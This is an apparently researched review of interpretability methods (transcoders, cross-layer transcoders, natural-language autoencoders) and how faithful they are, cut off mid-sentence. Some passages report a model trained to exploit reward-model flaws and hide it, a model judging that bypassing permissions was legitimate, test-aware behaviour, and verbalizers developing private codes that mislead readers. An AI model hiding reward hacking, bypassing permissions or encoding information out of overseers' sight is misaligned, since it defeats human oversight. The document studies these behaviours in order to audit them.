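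In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the copy and the original, then compared how the activations in each responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but have substantial room for improvement.

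### A latent for one data point

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can become unfaithful even when it replaces a single layer. The network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network finds the right solution, with one latent for each $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and one for each $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$.

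Olah then mixed in many copies of a single data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, which made up 5% of the data in the main example. The network was the same as before and did not treat $p$ specially. But the transcoder learned an additional latent, which contributes

$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. To see how it works, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the input $p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the latent has an activation of 1 and correctly writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. If only the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the product is 1 and the latent stays inactive.

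The sparsity penalty favors this solution. The faithful transcoder needs three active latents on $p$, one for each nonzero input, while the datapoint feature replaces all three with one. Using two fewer latents on 5% of the data lowers the average number of active latents by 0.1, with no loss of accuracy. This only works if the three ordinary latents stay inactive on $p$, and Olah found that they had rotated so that they no longer responded to it.

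The amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often $p$ occurred and how strong the sparsity penalty was. Both conditions can easily arise with language models, since web text is full of repeated notices and boilerplate. A datapoint feature would be correct if the model itself had memorised the text, so finding one in a transcoder does not show whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

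### Matching the Jacobian

The faithful and unfaithful transcoders have the same output on $p$, but they respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first output rises by 0.1 and its other outputs don't change. In the example above, the datapoint feature's activation rises from 1 to 1.1, which raises all three of the transcoder's outputs by 0.1.

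The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the tables are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the tables to the transcoder's training loss:

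$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

This is 6 in the example, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Comparing Jacobians makes more sense than comparing parameters, because one can reorder a layer's neurons, or scale up their input weights and scale down their output weights, without changing what the layer computes or its Jacobian.

Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would be extremely expensive. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, which is cheap:

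$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2.$$

If the entries of $v$ are randomly +1 or −1, the average equals the full squared difference. In the example, $v = (1,1,1)$ gives 12 and $v = (1,1,-1)$ gives 4. Two of the eight possible vectors give 12 and the other six give 4, for an average of 6.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary latents for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated. But a transcoder can also reduce the Jacobian-matching term without computing the way the model does. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active and still respond steeply to small changes in its input. It can then correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty proportional to activity, because an activation of 0.01 adds only a hundredth as much as an activation of 1. Olah reports that a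 penalty closer to a count of active latents helps significantly.

An exact match to the Jacobian may not be desirable. Researchers believe that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons through superposition, which means spreading each concept over several neurons that also help represent other concepts. If an active concept is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones for other things the neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would also reproduce those side effects.

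Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note shows that transcoders can be unfaithful in a simple setting, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

### How well real transcoders match

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoders' Jacobians with those of real language models. It measured the cosine similarity between the two, following *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues). At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a public transcoder scored only about 0.3.

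Nearly all of this came from latents that copy a single neuron, with encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match that neuron's weights. These copies made up about 9% of the dictionary and 64% of its activity. By themselves they scored as high as the whole transcoder, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05.

The latents that did not copy neurons also depended more on the random start. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different seeds, each with a million latents, only about 22,000 latents had a close match in the other run, and about half of those were neuron copies. In one of their two training set-ups, the latents that did not copy neurons stayed fairly close to their random initial directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. In the other, most live latents moved away from their starting directions.

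When the encoders started at neuron directions instead of random ones, training reached the same loss faster, and 92% of latents ended up with an encoder that resembled a neuron's (cosine above 0.5), compared with 11% after a random start. The loss therefore does little to determine whether the transcoder learns neuron-like latents.

This doesn't prove that the remaining latents are wrong, since Olah's argument about superposition implies that even a good transcoder might not match the Jacobian closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons matched it at least as well as the transcoder in late layers, but this comparison favours the neurons because their responses are part of the MLP block's own Jacobian. Transcoders also have latents for concepts that single neurons don't isolate. The best-matching transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase 76%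 of the time in a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts.

A transcoder is easier to judge on a model whose computation is already known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block. Only the eight most active neurons in a block contribute at each token, so the block's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, and compared each neuron's output vector with the most similar latent.

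The average cosine similarity was 0.709, against 0.465 for an SAE trained on the block's output. The closest of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24. Modelling the computation therefore recovered considerably more of the true structure than modelling the output alone. But the match was far from perfect, even though the transcoder's error was only 1% of the variance and the block had exactly the form that a transcoder assumes. The MLP blocks of ordinary language models do not have this form, so transcoders trained on them will probably recover less.

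### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out an entire step of a computation, because its early latents can write directly to later layers. In early 2026, a small team demonstrated this on a network whose parameters they had set by hand. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each +1 for true or −1 for false, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons,

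$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

and the second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, both XORs are true. Then $e = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are 0. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, which means true. If $c$ and $d$ were equal, $h$ would also be 0, and $i$ would be $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$.

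The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but only eight latents were ever active, all in the first layer. Four of these respond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true and write the result directly to the second layer's output. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs.

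In this circuit, the second layer does not use $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. In the real network, $i$ depends entirely on them, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the result. The team also trained per-layer transcoders, which did find the second step. Their second-layer latents read only $e$ to $h$ and were active only when the expression was true. However, per-layer transcoders could not have skipped the second layer, because their first-layer latents cannot write to its output.

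The team argues that the sparsity penalty encourages skipping because it makes extra decoder vectors almost free. In the training method of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty for a latent with activation $z$ is proportional to

$$\tanh(\kappa\, \|w\|\, z),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $w$ joins the latent's decoder vectors for all layers end to end. If the latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, $w$ has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Four separate latents, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4.

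The tanh function makes the difference even larger because it levels off at 1. With $\kappa = 4$ and an activation of 1, the penalty is 0.9993 for a latent that writes to one layer, 1.0000 for a latent that writes to four layers, and nearly 4 for four separate latents. A TopK limit, used instead of a penalty, restricts only the number of active latents, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

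This incentive is less obvious in the toy network. Either $e$ or $f$ is active on half of the inputs, either $g$ or $h$ is active on half, and $i$ is active on a quarter, so the network averages 1.25 active neurons per input. The transcoder used about two latents per input, so an exact copy of the network would have been sparser. The team standardised the activations before training, which could change the penalty on each solution. Still, the example is better evidence that perfect reconstruction can hide a missing step than that the penalty caused the omission.

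### Two explanations of a licence text

To look for the same effect in language models, the team trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer version had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly on the same activations, had similar numbers in every layer. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer design, not from GPT-2's activations alone.

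Existing transcoders were used to trace several dozen of Gemma 2 2B's predictions. Nearly all the contributions to the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but they were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders.

Cross-layer transcoders would be expected to produce these results if they skip steps, but they could also produce them when working as intended. If a model carries a concept unchanged through ten layers, a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent it once, at the first of them. That also concentrates latents and contributions in early layers. The two Gemma tools also came from different developers, so they may differ in more than their design.

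The team's most detailed case is the MIT licence, a short text that accompanies much open-source software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of late latents contributing to this prediction, one that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs in lists of such verbs. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling", and these latents had a similar effect on a licence the team had made up.

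The team found nothing in the cross-layer transcoder that corresponded to the verb latents. Its latents for "sell" were connected mainly to latents in the first two layers, many of which only identified particular tokens. The cross-layer transcoder therefore suggests that Gemma only looks up a memorised text, rather than combining general grammar with some memorised knowledge of the licence, as the other tool indicates.

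The experiments make it likely that Gemma has a general mechanism for verb forms, which the cross-layer graph leaves out, but they are weaker evidence of how much this mechanism contributes when nobody interferes with it. The team concedes that Gemma might really use a look-up table here and that the intermediate steps might be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. Olah's toy model suggests that the cross-layer transcoder could also have learned a datapoint feature for the licence, whatever Gemma does, because the licence appears so often in web text.

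Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar discrepancy on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not. They consider the cross-layer transcoder unfaithful here to the extent that this exchange also happens in the original model.

### Whether a skipped step matters

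One reader of the team's work objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than +1 and −1. The team agreed that this would be interesting but did not accept that definition of unfaithfulness. Two multiplication methods can be different even if they give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

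A circuit that agrees with the network on all inputs is good enough for predicting outputs, but not for predicting what happens when someone changes the network internally. In the example above, setting $e$ to 0 changes the network's result from 1 to 0. The transcoder's latents read only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which have not changed, so its circuit wrongly predicts that the result stays at 1. Anyone who wants to edit a model, or to find out which intermediate conclusion led to an action, needs a circuit that shows the steps the network actually uses.

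A second reader thought the licence case showed only that one transcoder had missed one group of latents. The team replied that the loss makes such omissions systematic and that they were working on more case studies. The reader's objection is reasonable, since a single example chosen because the tools disagree can't show how common disagreement is. A better test would randomly sample middle-layer latents that demonstrably affect the model's output and count how many have a counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder.

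As a remedy, the team had also proposed adding up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A latent that writes to four layers with vectors of length 1 would then count as 4 instead of 2. Another researcher had tried this on Qwen 3 models and reported little difference in how active latents were distributed over the layers.

This is some evidence against the team's explanation, but the result may instead be due to the formula. If the sum of the lengths is still inside the tanh function, the change has little effect on strongly active latents, because $\tanh(8)$ and $\tanh(16)$ are both practically 1. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder vector separately and adding up the results would make the penalty for writing to four layers about four times as large as for writing to one. It would also penalise latents that correctly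 represent a concept persisting over several layers, which is what cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture.

### Sparsity across layers and graph scores

The team suggests that a large excess of active latents in early layers is a warning sign. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison from a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Its cross-layer transcoder allows 360 active latents per token and can distribute them freely across the layers.

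Most places went to the middle of the model. Layer 16 received the most, at 14.36, and the last layer received only 0.90. The allocation largely follows how hard each layer is to reconstruct. When every layer had ten places, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Across layers 5 to 27, this unexplained variance had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of places a layer received.

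The first layers were an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 places, nearly as many as layer 16, although it is much easier to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues note that this fits the argument about decoder vectors, since early latents can help reconstruct all later layers. They give the same explanation for the small number of places in the last layers. But the extreme imbalance found in GPT-2 did not appear, so researchers need to compare an uneven distribution with how hard each layer is to reconstruct before treating it as a sign of skipping.

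Zhuo and colleagues report that free distribution raised two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced for attribution graphs. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to each part of the graph comes from identifiable sources and not from the transcoder's errors, rose from 0.894 to 0.902. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error, rose from 0.577 to 0.617. Zhuo and colleagues did not test faithfulness itself.

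A transcoder that skips steps could do well on the replacement score, because a shorter path has fewer places where errors can enter. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report cross-layer and per-layer graphs with similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but very different replacement scores, 0.61 and 0.37. For another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If every step passed on 80% of the influence, the shares that paths of these two lengths preserve would be

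$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80^{3.7} \approx 0.44.$$

A difference in path length alone could therefore produce a sizeable gap in replacement scores. Such a gap would not establish whether the model itself uses the shorter paths.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the parameters of two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled that of any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that connections across layers are unfaithful. These latents could also represent concepts that many neurons compute together, in which case their encoders shouldn't resemble any one neuron's.

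Intervening on the model can distinguish between these explanations. If several layers reinforce the same concept, preventing a later layer from reading what an earlier one wrote should leave most of the behaviour intact. If the later layer transforms an intermediate result, as in the XOR network, the behaviour should break down. The researchers who built that network propose this as the clearest causal test, but they have applied it only to the toy model, where each intermediate result has a separate direction and is easy to block.

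## Auditing tools that describe activations in words

A verbalizer describes an activation in sentences, so readers don't have to trace a graph or compare the passages that activate a latent. But a verbalizer is a language model, and it can write plausible sentences about almost any text, which makes it hard to tell whether a description depends on what the model under study computed.

### How researchers train verbalizers

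Patchscopes, the simplest kind of tool, needs no training. It inserts an activation into a new prompt in place of a placeholder word and lets the model complete a sentence such as "The name of the city is". LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) fine-tunes a copy of the model, called the verbalizer, to answer questions about activations. The questions and answers come from conversations that contain an explicit instruction. For example, when a user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, the verbalizer learns to answer that the assistant engages the user by presenting paradoxes. Activation Oracles add training on yes/no questions and on predicting the words around an activation.

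A question can also lead a verbalizer to invent an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers to answer questions, simple rewordings of the questions shifted scores by up to ten points. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one verbalizer made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ its description of an activation $h$, and $R$ the reconstructor (the model that rebuilds the activation), training minimises

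$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those with the smallest error. Explained variance is 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on Claude's summaries and rises to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The prompt for those summaries asked Claude to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Claude saw only the text, so the verbalizer first learns to present guesses about a text as if they were a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. However, some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They also warn that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains, and that nobody can tell which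 part of the activation led to a given statement.

A verbalizer can therefore produce two kinds of tool artifact. It may answer only from its own knowledge or from what it infers about the input text, adding nothing about how the model processed that text. In an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor may also learn a private code in which words lose their usual meanings.

### What the text alone gives away

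Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested verbalizers on a common benchmark of simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. LIT and Patchscopes received activations from a text that mentioned the country or athlete. For an input-only baseline, the same language model received the text and the question, but no activations. The average accuracies were as follows:

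| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT did not receive the text, so it must have identified the country or athlete from the activations. But it could have supplied the currency or sport itself. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations. When Llama answered from the recovered text, its accuracy again averaged 0.64.

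They also trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations. Its accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama verbalizer. Ministral can answer most of these questions when given the text, so it probably failed to recover even the text from the activations. The result shows how hard it is to read another model's activations, but not whether a Llama verbalizer reports anything beyond the input.

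A better test needs facts that only the model under study has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and fine-tuned Llama on their biographies. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before fine-tuning, this fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers then matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the shuffled ones Llama had learned. With made-up countries and foods, both methods scored zero.

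The scores may be low partly because the activations did not contain the facts, since a model can store a fact without retrieving it at the layers the researchers read. In a related experiment with made-up facts, a linear probe had an accuracy of only 0.18 to 0.38. But missing facts would not explain why the verbalizers preferred stereotypical answers, and that preference is good evidence that they used their own knowledge.

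The same problem affects one of the most impressive results for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the models that score answers during training, and to hide this. It had learned about the flaws from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Auditing agents with an NLA identified the cause without access to the training data, and some descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had learned from the same documents, and it is unclear whether the activations themselves contained the idea of exploiting flaws. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know what a model has learned. Starting the verbalizer from an unaltered Haiku would better test what the activations contained.

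Other experiments show that descriptions can depend on more than the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction for "this is a test" to Claude Opus 4.6's activations, its NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction made these mentions less frequent. This happened even on exam questions where Opus wrote nothing about being tested.

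Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case in which an NLA beat the input-only baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. Either Qwen's activations contained conclusions that it did not state when asked, or the verbalizer drew them itself. Training a model to write similar descriptions directly from the text would help distinguish these explanations.

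### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Readers can check many of the statements in NLA descriptions against the input, and many of these are false. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details were. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes when they read descriptions.

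Zhang and Turner found that an NLA trained from false statements reconstructed activations only slightly worse than a usual one. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one that started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the explained variance was 0.70 for the usual NLA and 0.68 for the other. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% for the usual NLA during reinforcement learning, and was only 0.7% for the other afterward.

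False descriptions can still help the reconstructor if they contain a few useful details. Even when Claude was making things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, and the NLA still explained 67% of the variance. False statements may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to use.

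There is a simple proof that reconstruction scores cannot rule this out. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, considers any reversible relabelling $\sigma$ of descriptions. Suppose $\sigma$ swaps "Russian" and "Korean" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

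The rebuilt activations are identical, but a person reading the descriptions would now get the user's language wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same point in philosophical terms, arguing that a sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. The proof does not show how often training leads to such codes. NLAs start from ordinary English, and a penalty for drifting from it makes wholesale relabelling unlikely.

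### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims. The method first rescales the cosine similarity between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{h}$, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

where the floor is the average similarity to activations from other texts. A language model then changes one claim in the description to a false alternative, and the reconstructor runs again. The claim counts as grounded if the score drops by more than a threshold.

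A public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on descriptions of web text. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Paraphrasing a description lowered its score only to 0.75, but masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The score therefore depends on the general theme, which many words convey together, and hardly on any single fact.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because, in a control test, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. One likely reason is that the descriptions repeat the same information. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example of a rhyming poem, nearly every paragraph of the description mentions a rabbit, so changing one mention would leave the others in place. The activations also contain little specific information. Probes recovered specific facts only about 6% of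 the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general theme, so most of the specific claims are probably guesses that fit the theme.

The edits need checking too. One language model that Dingeto tried changed the intended claim and nothing else in 68% of its edits. Most of its other edits also rewrote surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The published figures use edits from a different model, 99% of which were valid.

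### Private codes and an outside reconstructor

Nobody knows exactly which facts an activation from web text should contain, so Dingeto trained small transformers on artificial stories with five variable details. A character's name, a place and an object come before the point where the verbalizer's activation is taken. An activity and an ending come after it, so the activation cannot contain them.

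In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass and later juggled. The verbalizer correctly named Mia, but said she was at a market with a mirror and painted. This description scored 0.94. Changing "Mia" lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The reconstructor relied on three false words, one of which described an event that had not yet happened. False words served as codes like this in all five runs with standard training. For the details that carried a code, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80.

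To confirm that these codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. Grounding on the coded details fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded.

A drop in grounding could simply mean that the new reconstructor is worse, but a generally weak reconstructor would respond less to every claim, true or false. A private code predicts a loss only for the false claims. Suppose the original pair uses the false word "market" to mean "forest", but uses the true name "Mia" in its ordinary sense. A new reconstructor that interprets both words literally can no longer use "market" to rebuild the activation, but can still use "Mia". A reconstructor that was bad only at places and objects could produce a similar pattern if most of the true claims were about names. Comparing true and false claims about the same kind of detail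 would rule this out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse. Such tests can detect a code that depends on punctuation, word order or exact wording, but not the kind in Dingeto's stories. If "market" stands for "forest", a reconstructor that can process French may also decode "marché" as "forest".

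Denamganaï tested the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B with reconstructors from outside each NLA. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and eight false ones that changed one or two claims. The reconstructor turned the accounts and the NLA's description into vectors, then ranked the accounts by how close they were to the description. Gemma's reconstructor identified the true account from Qwen's descriptions as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. For Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than outside ones when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that the descriptions rely on some private conventions.

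A bigger problem than these conventions is that both NLAs' descriptions were a poor guide to which accounts were true. Denamganaï measures success as the share of the gap closed between a baseline with mismatched descriptions and a perfect ranking. A language model that read the descriptions closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, whereas one that read the conversation closed 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from.

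Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. New NLAs for the story models then stated those facts correctly, and no codes appeared. But this changes the model, so it cannot show what an existing model's activations mean. Bazzani and Mossing instead changed the NLA's training. For the last 50 steps, they rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made checkable claims considerably more accurate. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward also covers only claims a judge can check, so it does not directly ensure that claims about the model's thoughts are true.

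### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A description with errors could still help someone understand why a model behaved as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* using CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user prompts. When it finds some, an AI agent edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour then occurs.

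For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Its answer for `randomNum(10, 2)` was 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names caused this kind of mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult an Activation Oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

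None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by −0.005, −0.012 and −0.005 respectively, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and for different numbers of tool calls.

Opus did use the tools' outputs. In the `randomNum` case, the NLA's output described the model as generating a number between min and max, which pointed to the right cause. But misleading outputs cancelled out such successes. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but Opus could already see both in the conversation. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

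Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with another prompt. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this because training their NLAs for longer did not make them better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. But in a similar task, Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation, although the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In that case, at least, the verbalizer left out information that the activation contained.

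CHIVE favours methods that need only the conversation, because an agent could find every cause in the test by editing the prompt. Samuel Marks, who supervised the work, argues in a summary of it, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that interpretability is most useful where such experiments are impractical. For instance, it is hard to build a convincing test in which a model could kill someone, which makes it hard to tell whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. He still considers CHIVE a fair test, and the result lowered his confidence in the tools.

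Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs help researchers find explanations. They told older Claude models about four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, including the Russian replies to English prompts, without giving the causes. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. The faulty training data behind the Russian replies were real, but researchers might have thought to look for them without an NLA.

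Companies also use these tools to judge a model's motives. The summary gives the example of a finding that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, which is a claim about cause. The team regards tool outputs as only suggestive evidence for such claims, and notes that most case studies in system cards do not report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone.

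## Deciding whether a finding belongs to the model

Probes, sparse dictionaries, circuits and verbalizer descriptions are all simpler things that someone has fitted to a complicated network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a general framework on this observation. It treats every explanation as a surrogate model, a simple stand-in that should answer questions about the network correctly. The researcher chooses which questions matter, which explanations to consider and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

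$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big) \right],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(N)$ is the true answer for network $N$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the mismatch. For a linear probe, the questions concern the labels of activations, the candidates are all linear classifiers, and $D$ counts mistakes.

The framework distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

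- Estimation error: the result would change with another seed or sample, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for it.
- Misspecification: even the best candidate fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Claim mismatch: the researcher measured one thing and claimed another, for example that a network computes a concept because a linear probe can read it.

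Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and nulls with much of the claim mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are explaining, how badly their best explanation still fits, whether others fit as well, how uncertain the result is, which nulls it beats and how far the claim reaches. The following procedure adds some checks for trained tools:

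1. Word the claim so that it names what it is about.
2. List changes to the tool that would alter the pattern without raising the loss.
3. Choose a null for each rival source of the pattern.
4. Match the tool's capacity and training budget between the model and the null.
5. Repeat the analysis over seeds and settings.
6. Compare the size of the effect with the null, with uncertainty.
7. Try a tool with a different objective.
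8. Intervene on the model.
9. Claim no more than the results support.

The example test plan below checks the claim that RouteSAE's U-shaped layer weights reflect Llama 3.2 1B. Nobody has run the plan, and all its results are invented.

### Wording the claim

"The layer weights reflect the model" could mean that RouteSAE reliably gives the outer layers more weight, that it does so because of what Llama learned in training, or that word-level concepts are strongest in Llama's shallow layers and longer patterns in its deep ones. Shi and colleagues favour the last reading. They found this U-shaped weighting both during training and when running the finished tool, so it is not just left over from the router's early choices.

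The researcher should also decide in advance how to measure the pattern. If the tool covers eight layers with average probabilities $w_1$ to $w_8$, one possible score is

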